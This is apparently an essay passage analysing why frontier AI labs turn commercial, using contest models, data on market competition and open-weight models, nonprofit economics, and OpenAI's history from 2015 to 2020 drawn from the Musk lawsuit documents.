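Health insurers provide the best evidence against the capital explanation. In 1994, the national association of Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, a group of regional insurers, changed its rules to let them become for-profit. Plans that wanted to convert usually said they needed capital. CareFirst, which covered Maryland and neighbouring areas, said this when it proposed to convert and sell itself to a larger company, WellPoint, for about $1.4 billion.

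Maryland's insurance commissioner rejected the deal in 2003. He objected to the price, how the board had reached its decision and the large bonuses promised to executives, and he was not persuaded that CareFirst needed to convert. More than twenty years later, CareFirst is still a nonprofit with over three million members. It evidently could survive without shareholders, although it might have grown faster with them.

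Access to capital is most convincing as an explanation for conversion when an organisation is growing fast and has few assets to borrow against. Frontier labs resemble the HMOs more than CareFirst in this respect. But the health care cases also give a good reason to check a lab's accounts before accepting its claim that it had no choice.

### How value raises the cost

Those who think value is the main cause of the pull toward monetisation can argue that frontier AI is expensive partly because it is valuable. Companies that expect large profits bid up the price of chips and the pay of researchers for everyone, including nonprofits.

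Chip prices include a lot of profit. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earned $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion in its last financial year, according to Fortune (2026). Its costs and taxes came to $95.8 billion. At a more ordinary profit margin of 15%, it would have charged about $113 billion for the same products, a little over half its actual revenue. Some of Nvidia's profit comes from its lack of close competitors, but it could not charge such prices if its customers expected to earn little from AI.

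The same competition affects rented computers. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on computing booked at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it books years ahead (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Demand for AI output appears to be growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- or fourfold, according to an informal analysis described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and would still not meet demand.

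AI research would be cheaper without all this bidding, but donations would still cover little of the cost. If the lab that spends $10 billion a year divided its budget as Anthropic's was divided in 2025, about $7 billion would go to computing and $3 billion to staff and other costs. Two very generous assumptions are that computing would cost half as much without the bidding, and that the entire $3 billion is pay, which would fall by three quarters to undo the fourfold rises that EleutherAI's former staff received. The budget would then be $4.25 billion, and donations of $0.2 billion would cover less than 5% of it.

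So the reply is correct about the size of the gap, but the gap remains. The reply is also incomplete, because demand can lower costs over time. Chipmakers have improved AI chips so quickly because they expected to sell millions of them. If nobody would pay for AI, a lab might face less competition for researchers, but it would probably have much worse chips.

This calculation holds the amount of computing fixed, but rivals who expect large profits from frontier AI also raise the amount a lab needs to stay at the frontier.

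### Why investors fill the gap

A funding gap gives a lab a reason to look for investors, but investors put money in because they expect the lab to capture some of AI's value, not because it needs the money.

Suppose the lab asks investors for the missing $9.8 billion, and they want a return of 20% a year for five years. They need $24.4 billion back on average. If they think the lab has a 10% chance of success and will otherwise be worthless, their stake must be worth $244 billion when it succeeds. In general, investors who put in *I* for *t* years and require an annual return *r* need a stake worth at least *I*(1 + *r*)^*t*/*p* if the lab succeeds, where *p* is the chance of success.

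This calculation also shows how a temporary need for money can create lasting commercial pressure. The lab wanted $9.8 billion for one year's research, but its investors now expect a stake worth 25 times as much. If it runs short again the following year, it must convince them or someone else that those returns are still coming. The Super Collider's physicists could not have promised investors such returns, so the cost of their project never pushed them to run it as a business.

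The cost of frontier AI makes a lab need outside money, and its economic value makes investors willing to supply it. For a lab with a large funding gap, the usual route to commercialisation depends on both, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the change. It is more useful to ask which of them changed just before a lab took a particular step.

Anthropic's recent finances do not fit the cost explanation well. Shortly before it listed its shares, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, as Mowshowitz pointed out. It then raised another $81.3 billion, though it was in no immediate danger of running out of money.

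Defenders of the cost explanation can point to Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, which total about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over twenty years, that would be about $45 billion a year, more than any conceivable group of donors could pay. At that rate, $131 billion would last less than three years without other income.

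But Anthropic chose to sign those contracts, and it could hardly have done so without expecting much more revenue from customers. It now needs that revenue to meet its commitments.

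## Competition between labs and the price of staying at the frontier

The leading labs set the frontier, so a lab must spend billions of dollars on computing to stay there largely because other labs do. If every lab cut its budget by 90%, AI would advance more slowly, but mostly the same labs would probably still lead. Competition may therefore push labs to commercialise much more than the value of AI does.

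### A contest for a fixed prize

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model of this kind of spending in 1980. He had in mind people competing for government favours, such as a monopoly licence, but economists now also apply the model to research races. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a version of it to divide profits between two AI firms.

Suppose *n* labs compete for a prize worth *V*, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A lab that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *Y* has an expected profit of

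*Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

One more dollar of spending raises its expected winnings by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)². The lab should keep spending until that gain falls to one dollar. Identical labs all spend the same amount, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x* and the total is *nx*. The condition becomes *V*(*n* − 1)*x*/(*nx*)² = 1, which gives

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

If the prize is worth $100 billion, the results are as follows.

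| Labs | Each spends | All spend together | Each lab's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $0 | $100 billion |
| 2 | $25 billion | $50 billion | $25 billion |
| 3 | $22.2 billion | $66.7 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 5 | $16 billion | $80 billion | $4 billion |
| 10 | $9 billion | $90 billion | $1 billion |

A lab with no competitors spends nothing because it will win anyway. Two competing labs together spend half the value of the prize, although each would still have an even chance of winning if both spent a tenth as much. A lab that cut its budget alone would lose more from its lower chance of winning than it would save.

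Total spending is *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*, where *V* is the value of the prize and *n* is the number of labs. It doubles if the prize doubles, but it is zero if there is only one lab, however large the prize, because a lab without rivals doesn't need to spend to win.

Suppose, in the same model, that a nonprofit lab refuses to sell anything and has $0.2 billion in donations, and its only rival is a company that wants the $100 billion. The company's best choice is to spend about $4.3 billion, which leaves the nonprofit with a 4.5% chance of winning. If there are two companies, each spends about $25 billion, mainly to beat the other company, and the nonprofit's chance drops to 0.4%. To have a 10% chance, the nonprofit would need $1 billion against one company but $5.5 billion against two.

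### What a lone lab would still have to pay

The prize in Tullock's model already exists, but somebody has to build a frontier model before anyone can profit from it. Even a lab without rivals would therefore have to spend money, and rivalry can't explain that part of the cost.

A lab with no rivals could wait for the price of computing to fall. If AI chips kept improving at their recent rate, computing that costs $10 billion today would cost about $1.4 billion in five years, although chips would probably improve more slowly if nobody else were buying them.

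A more valuable prize also attracts more rivals. Before subtracting the cost of entry, *F*, each of *n* labs competing for a prize worth *V* expects a profit of *V*/*n*². New labs should keep arriving until this profit falls to about *F*, which happens when *n* is roughly the square root of *V*/*F*. If entry costs $10 billion, a $100 billion prize leaves room for three labs and a $1 trillion prize leaves room for ten.

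The model also assumes that one lab takes the whole prize. *Search Contests* (2026) uses AI labs as an example of competitors that can profit at the same time and whose prize is not fixed. This seems right, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have large sales. Labs should spend less if more than one can profit, because the incentive to outspend a rival depends on how much more first place pays than second.

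Economists also disagree about how much of a prize's value rivals spend competing for it. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that two equal rivals who fight a series of battles always spend less than the prize is worth. But in one version of the contest in *Search Contests*, total spending equals the value of the prize. Because the share depends on the model, the 80% that five labs spend in Tullock's model is not a forecast.

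### Why labs find it hard to slow down together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies how fast labs choose to go. Its scenario starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any lab would destroy every lab's future profits. Each lab gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the extra danger.

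In the main example, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. An equal limit on every lab's research, set to maximise their joint profits, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Even labs that cared only about profit would want such a limit if it bound everyone.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose this speed, so the model is not evidence of whether real labs will race as fast. The model can still help separate the motives for racing. At the assumed speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for other labs' losses would justify giving up a reduction of only 0.0075, so competition for the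 prize must explain the rest.

In Tullock's model, each lab spends less as the number of labs grows beyond two. In Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs, provided that the total danger at a given speed stays the same, because each lab then bears a smaller share of that danger. If every additional lab adds its own danger, each lab may slow down, but the overall risk still rises in his examples.

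Leaders of two frontier labs have said that they would prefer to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These remarks are fairly weak evidence of what either man would do, because neither gives anything up by offering to pause on a condition that nobody expects rivals to meet.

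Fudenberg and Koh, who begin their paper with this exchange, explain when such an offer could be sincere. If the danger is small compared with the profit from better technology, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. If the danger is large, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Both firms stop by a definite point if each can see immediately whether the other has stopped, but they may continue until disaster strikes if they find out too slowly.

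In their model, a firm with no rival also keeps developing for a while, because better technology earns more. The technology's value can therefore lead a lab to keep developing even without competition, an effect that Tullock's model leaves out because its prize is fixed.

Antitrust law may make an agreement between labs even harder. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that fear of antitrust action could deter labs from cooperating even on safety, and proposes legal protection for arrangements such as a joint pause. But a pause could protect the labs' profits as well as the public. *Antitrust in Nonprofit Sector* (Philipson and Posner) argues that altruistic organisations gain from market power just as other firms do, so a lab's good intentions are a poor reason to exempt it from competition law.

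The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by going faster.

### Falling prices and open-weight rivals

Labs also compete for customers, which pushes prices towards cost. In the earlier example, rivals could undercut the $110 subscription until its price reached $20.

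*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to many companies' models. It found that the price of using a model as good as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. The number of organisations offering models on the marketplace rose from 43 to 85 during 2025.

Yet the average price that customers paid per token, a small chunk of text, hardly changed, because they kept moving to better models. A lab can hold its prices only if it keeps improving what it sells. The most popular model usually held that position for only a few months, and none of the ten leading models of December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. A lab that stopped developing new models to profit from its latest one would soon lose most of that profit.

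Cutting prices does not help much either. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a company that cuts a model's price by 10% sells only slightly more than 10% more tokens, so its revenue barely changes while it has to process more tokens. Some of those extra sales probably come from competitors, so the industry's revenue would probably fall if every company cut its prices. These estimates are preliminary and short-run, and cheaper AI may create many new uses over several years.

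The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, another measure of competition, adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and *n* equal companies score 10,000/*n*. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the index for the market in running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086, which is like going from 2.2 equal companies to 4.8, or roughly from two labs to five in Tullock's contest. The paper concludes that the market is correcting itself. That seems a little optimistic, since any market above 1,800 counted as highly concentrated under the American merger guidelines of 2023.

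Much of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with suitable computers can run these models, so several companies can sell access to the same model and undercut each other. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability, yet accounted for under 30% of tokens.

That changed in 2026. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated the share of OpenRouter's traffic that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

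| Week beginning | All models, tokens | Closed models from the four labs | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four labs lost most of their share in six months, although their traffic nearly tripled. The figures probably exaggerate their commercial losses, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily and leading labs charge much more per token. Taboga cites a study of 2025 data in which closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open ones $0.23. At those prices, a 23% share of tokens would still bring in about 71% of the revenue.

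Open models can also lower prices without winning customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points to Chinese companies whose prices followed those of DeepSeek, which makes cheap open-weight models, even for customers who never switched to it. Buyers who could switch are in a good position to bargain. According to Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, a closed lab's best response is to cut prices for customers in the middle of the market while keeping those who value AI most on premium models. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that closed labs kept considerable power over prices in high-value work.

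Open-weight rivals are not always cheap. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its closest equivalent. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, cost $15 per million, half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

After Kimi K3's release, the largest share price falls Taboga reports were at two other Chinese labs, Zhipu AI (35%) and MiniMax (17%). Futures linked to OpenAI fell by 5% and those linked to Anthropic by less than 2%. There was a lot of other financial news that week, so Kimi K3 may not have caused all of these falls. Still, Taboga plausibly argues that customers buy a reliable service with software, support and legal guarantees, so the labs in most danger are those with little to sell except a model. Moonshot itself soon had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the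 computers to meet demand.

A nonprofit that sold only access to its models would resemble Zhipu more than Google. It would have to cover its research costs from that one product while competitors kept driving down the price.

Competition therefore weakens one motive for monetisation, the desire for profit, and strengthens another, the need for revenue. In Tullock's model, going from two labs to five cuts each lab's expected profit from $25 billion to $4 billion and raises the share of its expected winnings that it spends from half to four fifths. A lab in a crowded market may behave more commercially while making less money, as OpenAI did when it cut its prices in 2026 and still ran large losses.

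### How nonprofits fare against companies

Competition does not always drive nonprofits out or make them convert. Philipson and Lakdawalla (2001) argued in *Medical Care Output and Productivity in the Nonprofit Sector* that it can even favour them, because the people behind a nonprofit care about what it produces as well as about money.

Suppose no clinic can treat a patient for less than $100. Companies will leave the business if the price falls below that, but a nonprofit whose donors value each treatment at $20 will carry on unless the price falls below $80. In general, an organisation that values each unit of its output at *a* can survive as long as *p* + *a* is at least *m*, where *p* is the price and *m* is the lowest possible average cost. If there are enough such nonprofits to serve everyone, they will drive the companies out.

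Nonprofits also pay less tax and receive gifts of money and labour. In *The nonprofit sector and industry performance*, Lakdawalla and Philipson (2006) concluded that nonprofits behave like companies with lower costs and have a competitive advantage. In an earlier paper, *Nonprofit Production and Competition*, they predicted that the nonprofit share of an industry would rise with the number of firms. They also expected nonprofits to invest more than companies in research that lowers costs.

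The theory fits American hospitals quite well, since most of them are nonprofits, but it fits frontier AI badly because somebody has to cover the shortfall. A clinic with 10,000 patients a year needs $200,000 from donors to cover the missing $20 per patient, whereas a frontier lab would need billions.

Philipson and Lakdawalla also noted that if nonprofits had higher costs than companies, nobody in their model would choose to run one. A nonprofit frontier lab may be in that position. It saves some tax, but it cannot sell shares to pay for computers or give shares to researchers. By their reasoning, competition should favour the nonprofit form only where tax breaks and donations are worth more than access to investors.

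Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, asked why a completely selfish founder would choose to run a nonprofit. Like Hansmann, they answered that customers, staff and donors will trust her more. She can still spend a surplus on better offices or shorter hours, but a dollar of perks is worth only *d* dollars to her, where *d* is less than 1. Nonprofit status therefore costs her (1 − *d*) times the surplus, and she accepts it if the extra trust is worth more than that.

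If *d* is 0.5, nonprofit status costs her $5 million when the surplus is $10 million, which higher prices or donations might well make up, but $5 billion when the surplus is $10 billion. Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. This is the simplest form of the temptation argument, and it does not depend on rivals. Competition that reduced the surplus would make nonprofit status less of a sacrifice.

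They added that competition can make the status unnecessary, because customers who can easily leave need less protection from a dishonest seller. This is less reassuring for AI, because the victims of a dangerous model may be people who never bought anything from the lab and so can't respond by switching to a competitor.

Competition can also change what a nonprofit does without changing its legal form. *The Nature of the (Nonprofit) Firm* (Klein, 2007) reports a comparison of American hospitals in different local markets by the economists Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols. Nonprofit hospitals that faced more for-profit competitors were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones. Local differences in patients could explain part of this pattern, but it suggests that a lab could remain a nonprofit and still let its rivals' business decisions shape its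 research.

Some competition may help a nonprofit serve its mission. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) found signs that elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and churches. These institutions still performed their basic missions reasonably well, and he thought this was probably because they had to compete. A nonprofit AI lab with no competitors might serve its researchers' interests instead of the public's.

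### Whether the mission requires a frontier model

The cost and competition arguments both depend on a mission-driven lab needing to be at the frontier. A lab that does not need to be there can avoid most of the expense by letting others lead.

Critics of OpenAI's restructuring rejected this assumption. In her 2025 ProMarket article, written while OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control, Chan Loui explained that a charity can change its purpose only if that purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. OpenAI could argue that its purpose was impracticable because investors would not fund a company under nonprofit control. AI experts worried about the technology's dangers replied that OpenAI could develop AGI more slowly, because its overriding purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, "not to be the first to develop AGI".

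OpenAI's founding documents give this reading a good deal of support. The certificate of incorporation allows the nonprofit to pursue its purpose by "conducting and/or funding" AI research, so it does not have to build anything itself. Under the Charter, the mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to achieve it, which is consistent with the promise to assist a rival close to AGI. But the Charter's argument for technical leadership counts against this reading.

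One argument for paying to stay at the frontier is that a lab behind it has little say in how AI develops. In the 2024 podcast interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, the host, Rob Wiblin, said OpenAI would have become irrelevant if it had accepted only donations. Chan Loui called this "absolutely right", so she accepted the case for taking investment in 2019 while opposing the later plan for the nonprofit to give up control.

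Wiblin also doubted that even hundreds of billions of dollars in grants would give the nonprofit as much influence as control of a leading lab. He said foundations in the field struggle to give away more than a few billion dollars because there are too few good projects outside the companies. This is a serious objection to replacing a lab with a grant-maker, but it supports keeping control of a frontier lab rather than giving up control so that the lab can stay at the frontier.

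The reply that others would race anyway leaves out the fact that each additional lab makes the race more intense. In Tullock's model, the *n*th lab to enter raises total spending by *V*/(*n*(*n* − 1)), where *V* is the value of the prize. With a prize of $100 billion, a second lab adds $50 billion, a third adds $16.7 billion and a sixth adds only $3.3 billion. The excuse is therefore poor for an early entrant and much better for a late one. OpenAI entered when Google had few serious rivals. By 2025 Altman could speak of a world with "many great AGI companies". In such a world, one more lab makes less difference, but each lab also has less influence over the rest.

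Gan finds that when one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down too, but only part of the way. A cautious lab at the frontier therefore does some good, but much less than a rule that binds every lab.

There is some evidence that leading labs influence each other on safety. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. OpenAI released a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Government pressure was also growing at the time, so Anthropic's example was probably not the only cause. Anthropic credited the original idea to ARC Evals, a small nonprofit that tested other organisations' models and had no frontier model of its own. The idea may have spread faster because a leading lab adopted it.

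The OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Altman is evidence against the view that staying at the frontier serves a lab's mission, because a position there does little for the mission if the people responsible for it cannot direct the lab.

A lab slightly behind the frontier can also influence the leaders. Within eight months of DeepSeek's release of R1, OpenAI published its own open-weight models, which Taboga sees as partly a response to open competition. However, a lab that can influence prices and openness may not be able to influence safety, and DeepSeek was still close enough to the frontier to worry its rivals.

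Open weights also weaken the claim that a lab must train frontier models in order to study them. Taboga reports that the gap between the best open and closed models remains narrow. A nonprofit can examine an open model's inner workings for the cost of running it. It would still miss whatever is new in the best closed models, and it would have no say in when a company releases its next model.

A lab also doesn't need the best model to find users. Demirer and colleagues ranked the tokens they studied by the ability of the model used, and found that even at the 90th percentile, customers were using models well below the best available. Translation and role-play needed much less ability than programming. A lab that stopped competing at the frontier could still do useful work and earn some money from it, at a fraction of the cost.

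## OpenAI from 2015 to 2026: which cause explains each step

OpenAI took its main commercial steps years apart and under very different conditions, so its history helps test the competing explanations. Each step could have come from present demand (customers already willing to pay), expected value (the hope of huge profits later), the cost of computers and staff, or fear of rivals. A cause has to exist before the decision it explains, so dates can rule some of these out.

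Most of the internal documents became public through a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competing lab. OpenAI responded by publishing emails and notes it had selected, and Musk's lawyers were selective too. Passages in OpenAI's posts that hurt its case therefore deserve more trust than passages that help it.

### A nonprofit with modest costs

The founders considered an ordinary company from the start. In November 2015 Musk wrote to Altman that the planned structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. The email appears in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit. Musk worried that staff would have muddled incentives if they received a nonprofit salary and stock from Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran. Musk did not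 mention a need for capital.

OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit partly because they expected the work to be cheap. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) recalled their early belief that progress depended more on top researchers' ideas than on supercomputers. People often remember their past reasons too kindly, but a February 2016 email supports this account. In it, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that "massive clusters help" but "play a less important role" than talented people.

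Altman and Greg Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not give (OpenAI, 2024, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*). The nonprofit eventually collected $137 million in cash, more than Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise, and less than a third of it came from Musk. It also received computing credits and discounts worth at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses, and $1.8 million from Amazon's.

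Expected value and rivalry were both present in those early years. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk warned his co-founders in February 2016 that DeepMind was more likely to succeed every year. Neither was enough to make them start a for-profit company. The clearest difference between 2015 and later years is that the founders expected costs to be low, although their ideals presumably mattered too.

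### The computing estimates of 2017

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about how much computing power a lab needed. He told Musk that a large cluster used to let a lab run more experiments, but not bigger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment. He estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive lab needed was now 10 to 100 times larger.

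A month later he asked for an increase from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors. He estimated that over the next year they would cost no more than $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run. But he also expected hardware spending to grow exponentially, and thought the lab could ultimately build AGI "with less than $10B in hardware".

Donors could easily have paid the $18 million, but nowhere near $10 billion. The cost explanation therefore works for 2017 only if it refers to expected cost, just as the value explanation must refer to expected value.

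Sutskever's email gives some support to both cost and rivalry as causes. He compared AI to physics, where cleverness doesn't help if the particle accelerator is too small. This implies a minimum cost even for a lab without competitors. He also estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 processors, and wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". The cost of such an advantage depends on how much rival labs spend.

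Talks about a for-profit began almost at once. On July 13, the day after Sutskever's email, Brockman reported that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman said he and Sutskever agreed. On July 21 Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a sequence: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit that also made hardware from 2018, and a government project at some unknown later date.

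OpenAI's system beat the best human players of one-on-one Dota 2 on August 11, and Musk called this "the triggering event". But the founders were already discussing a for-profit in July, according to the emails. Sutskever testified that the discussion followed a win over a top player, which is slightly inaccurate unless he meant a July win over one of the lab's own strong test players.

OpenAI released its first commercial product in 2020, about three years after these talks. It had nothing to sell in 2017, so customer demand at the time cannot explain the plan.

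Expected value can explain this step. The founders negotiated with Musk for six weeks over a new company, which he wanted to control as majority owner and chief executive. On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman told him that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also admitted that "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" had driven their own decisions, and that they had not challenged his demand for control because they thought their equity was good enough.

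This is the best evidence in the emails for temptation, because two of the participants wrote it at the time, it reflects badly on them, and OpenAI itself published it. It shows that the prospect of money affected the terms the two were willing to accept, but not that they would have wanted a company if research had stayed cheap. In the same email, they offered to give up their equity to keep working with Musk.

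Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he would be providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations while Musk withheld his money. Donations also brought pressure, because a nonprofit that depends on one large donor has to worry about what he wants.

### What Brockman wrote in his journal

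Musk's lawyers obtained a private journal in which Brockman recorded meetings and his own thoughts. Its best-known line, from 2017, is "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Lawyers put the line to him at the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Atkins's *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (2026) reports that he wrote it days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

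Brockman testified that the line was an "expression of a frustration, not a plan", according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. The context supports him slightly, because in the extract Tom's Hardware published, the question follows remarks about getting away from Musk and whether Musk was the leader Brockman would choose. But in an earlier deposition, Brockman had accepted that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive and said "it definitely mattered", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026), a post on a blog that follows AI lawsuits.

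The Republic reported that another entry considers whether "we should just flip to a for profit". On November 6, 2017, after breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". The founders used "b-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts from the November notes to show that Musk had quoted them misleadingly. They contain a ranking of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted:

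1. A public benefit corporation with a suitable control structure.
2. A nonprofit with a lot of funding.
3. Leaving to do something of their own.

OpenAI fairly presents the list as proof that they were open to staying a nonprofit if it could raise enough money, but cost alone doesn't easily explain the list's order. If cost were the only reason for wanting a company, a well-funded nonprofit should have been at least as good. They may have preferred a company because its shares would help with hiring, since Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing recruits almost entirely over pay. They may also have wanted the shares for themselves.

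The November notes also count against the cost explanation, because a shortage of money was evidently not holding up the research that autumn. Brockman put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at $150 million at most, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

Still, $150 million for one year was more than the nonprofit ever raised in cash. Brockman also recorded Musk's view that donors would "run to the hills" when they heard the $10 billion figure. So the notes are evidence against an immediate funding shortage in 2017, but not against an expected one.

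Donors kept giving, however. Musk complained in the same conversation that he had supplied 70% of the cash. He gave less than $45 million in total, so if his percentage was right, OpenAI had received at most about $64 million by then, and more than half of the $137 million came later, mostly from other donors.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in her ruling that sent the case to trial, found that Brockman's notes could be read in different ways, one of which would support Musk's claim of fraud. The most natural reading is that Brockman wanted a company both for the mission and for himself. A person with two reasons for a decision may not know which one moved him. The expected cost gave Brockman a respectable reason to do something he also wanted to do for money.

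### From donations to capped profits

In January 2018, OpenAI considered raising $10 billion by selling digital tokens to the public, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary, but it gave up the idea within weeks. Musk warned that the sale would cause "a massive loss of credibility".

On January 31 Brockman told Musk that potential backers who believed AGI might arrive within ten years had expressed an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments."

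These people were judging the same technology and the same lab, so the difference must lie in what they would get back. Suppose someone has $10 million and sees a 2% chance that an investment in OpenAI will return a hundredfold. Her expected return is $20 million if she invests the money and nothing if she donates it. Brockman was looking for so much money because AGI is expensive to build, and the difference in expected return explains why he found more of it among investors than donors.

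The email was also a pitch to OpenAI's largest donor. In it, Brockman said that the lab should "try our best to remain a non-profit" and called the moral high ground its biggest tool. Less than three months earlier, he had written privately that he wanted a company. He also planned to grow the lab from about 40 people at the beginning of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, so a good part of the expected cost came from the founders' own ambitions.

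Musk was most concerned about competing with Google. He wrote that day that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and soon afterwards proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". He left the board in February. In December he told the others that without a dramatic change he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at zero, and that they should raise billions per year or forget it.

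Nine days before that email, Altman had told Musk that OpenAI "should have enough for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth". Less than three months later, OpenAI announced its capped-profit company. The founders changed the structure to pay for a much larger lab than the one they had, not because OpenAI was running out of money. Altman's estimate may, however, have included money that investors had already promised.

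OpenAI estimated in 2019 that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. It had received 1.4% of that in cash donations, or 2.4% including cloud credits. The new company raised more than $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft, together about eight times what donors had given in cash.

Cost therefore best explains the 2019 decision, and expected value made it possible. Rivalry mattered too, but it is hard to separate from cost. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned", but did not say how much of the hurry was due to Google.

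The cap is some evidence that temptation was not the only cause, because founders who cared only about money would be unlikely to have limited their own returns. The arrangement had other terms that a greedy founder would avoid. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a lab that shared its values even if investors received nothing, and according to a message to Musk drafted in October 2022, the board could cancel all equity if safety required it.

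A capped stake could still make someone very rich. Brockman testified that his was worth nearly $30 billion, though he had invested none of his own money in OpenAI, Newsday (2026) reported. He defended himself by saying that when he received the stake in 2018, there was no sign that OpenAI would ever succeed financially, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026). That was true of its sales, but OpenAI expected success to be lucrative. Its 2019 announcement predicted that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff.

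### A product built to impress investors

In March 2019 OpenAI hoped to put off the question of how to earn a return until it had created safe AGI. It later explained that by 2020 it needed to show its technology could make money before AGI in order to raise more capital, "so we built our first product". The product let software developers pay to use GPT-3, then OpenAI's latest language model.

OpenAI sold its technology so that it could raise money, the reverse of the usual order. A few million dollars of sales would hardly matter to a lab planning to spend billions, but they let investors who had been asked to believe in a distant payoff see whether anyone wanted the technology. Customers' willingness to pay first mattered as evidence for investors, and OpenAI needed that evidence because of its costs.

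OpenAI also said that releasing the product taught it how much safety in the real world differed from what it had expected in the lab. This may well be true, but it describes a benefit of the decision rather than the reason for it.

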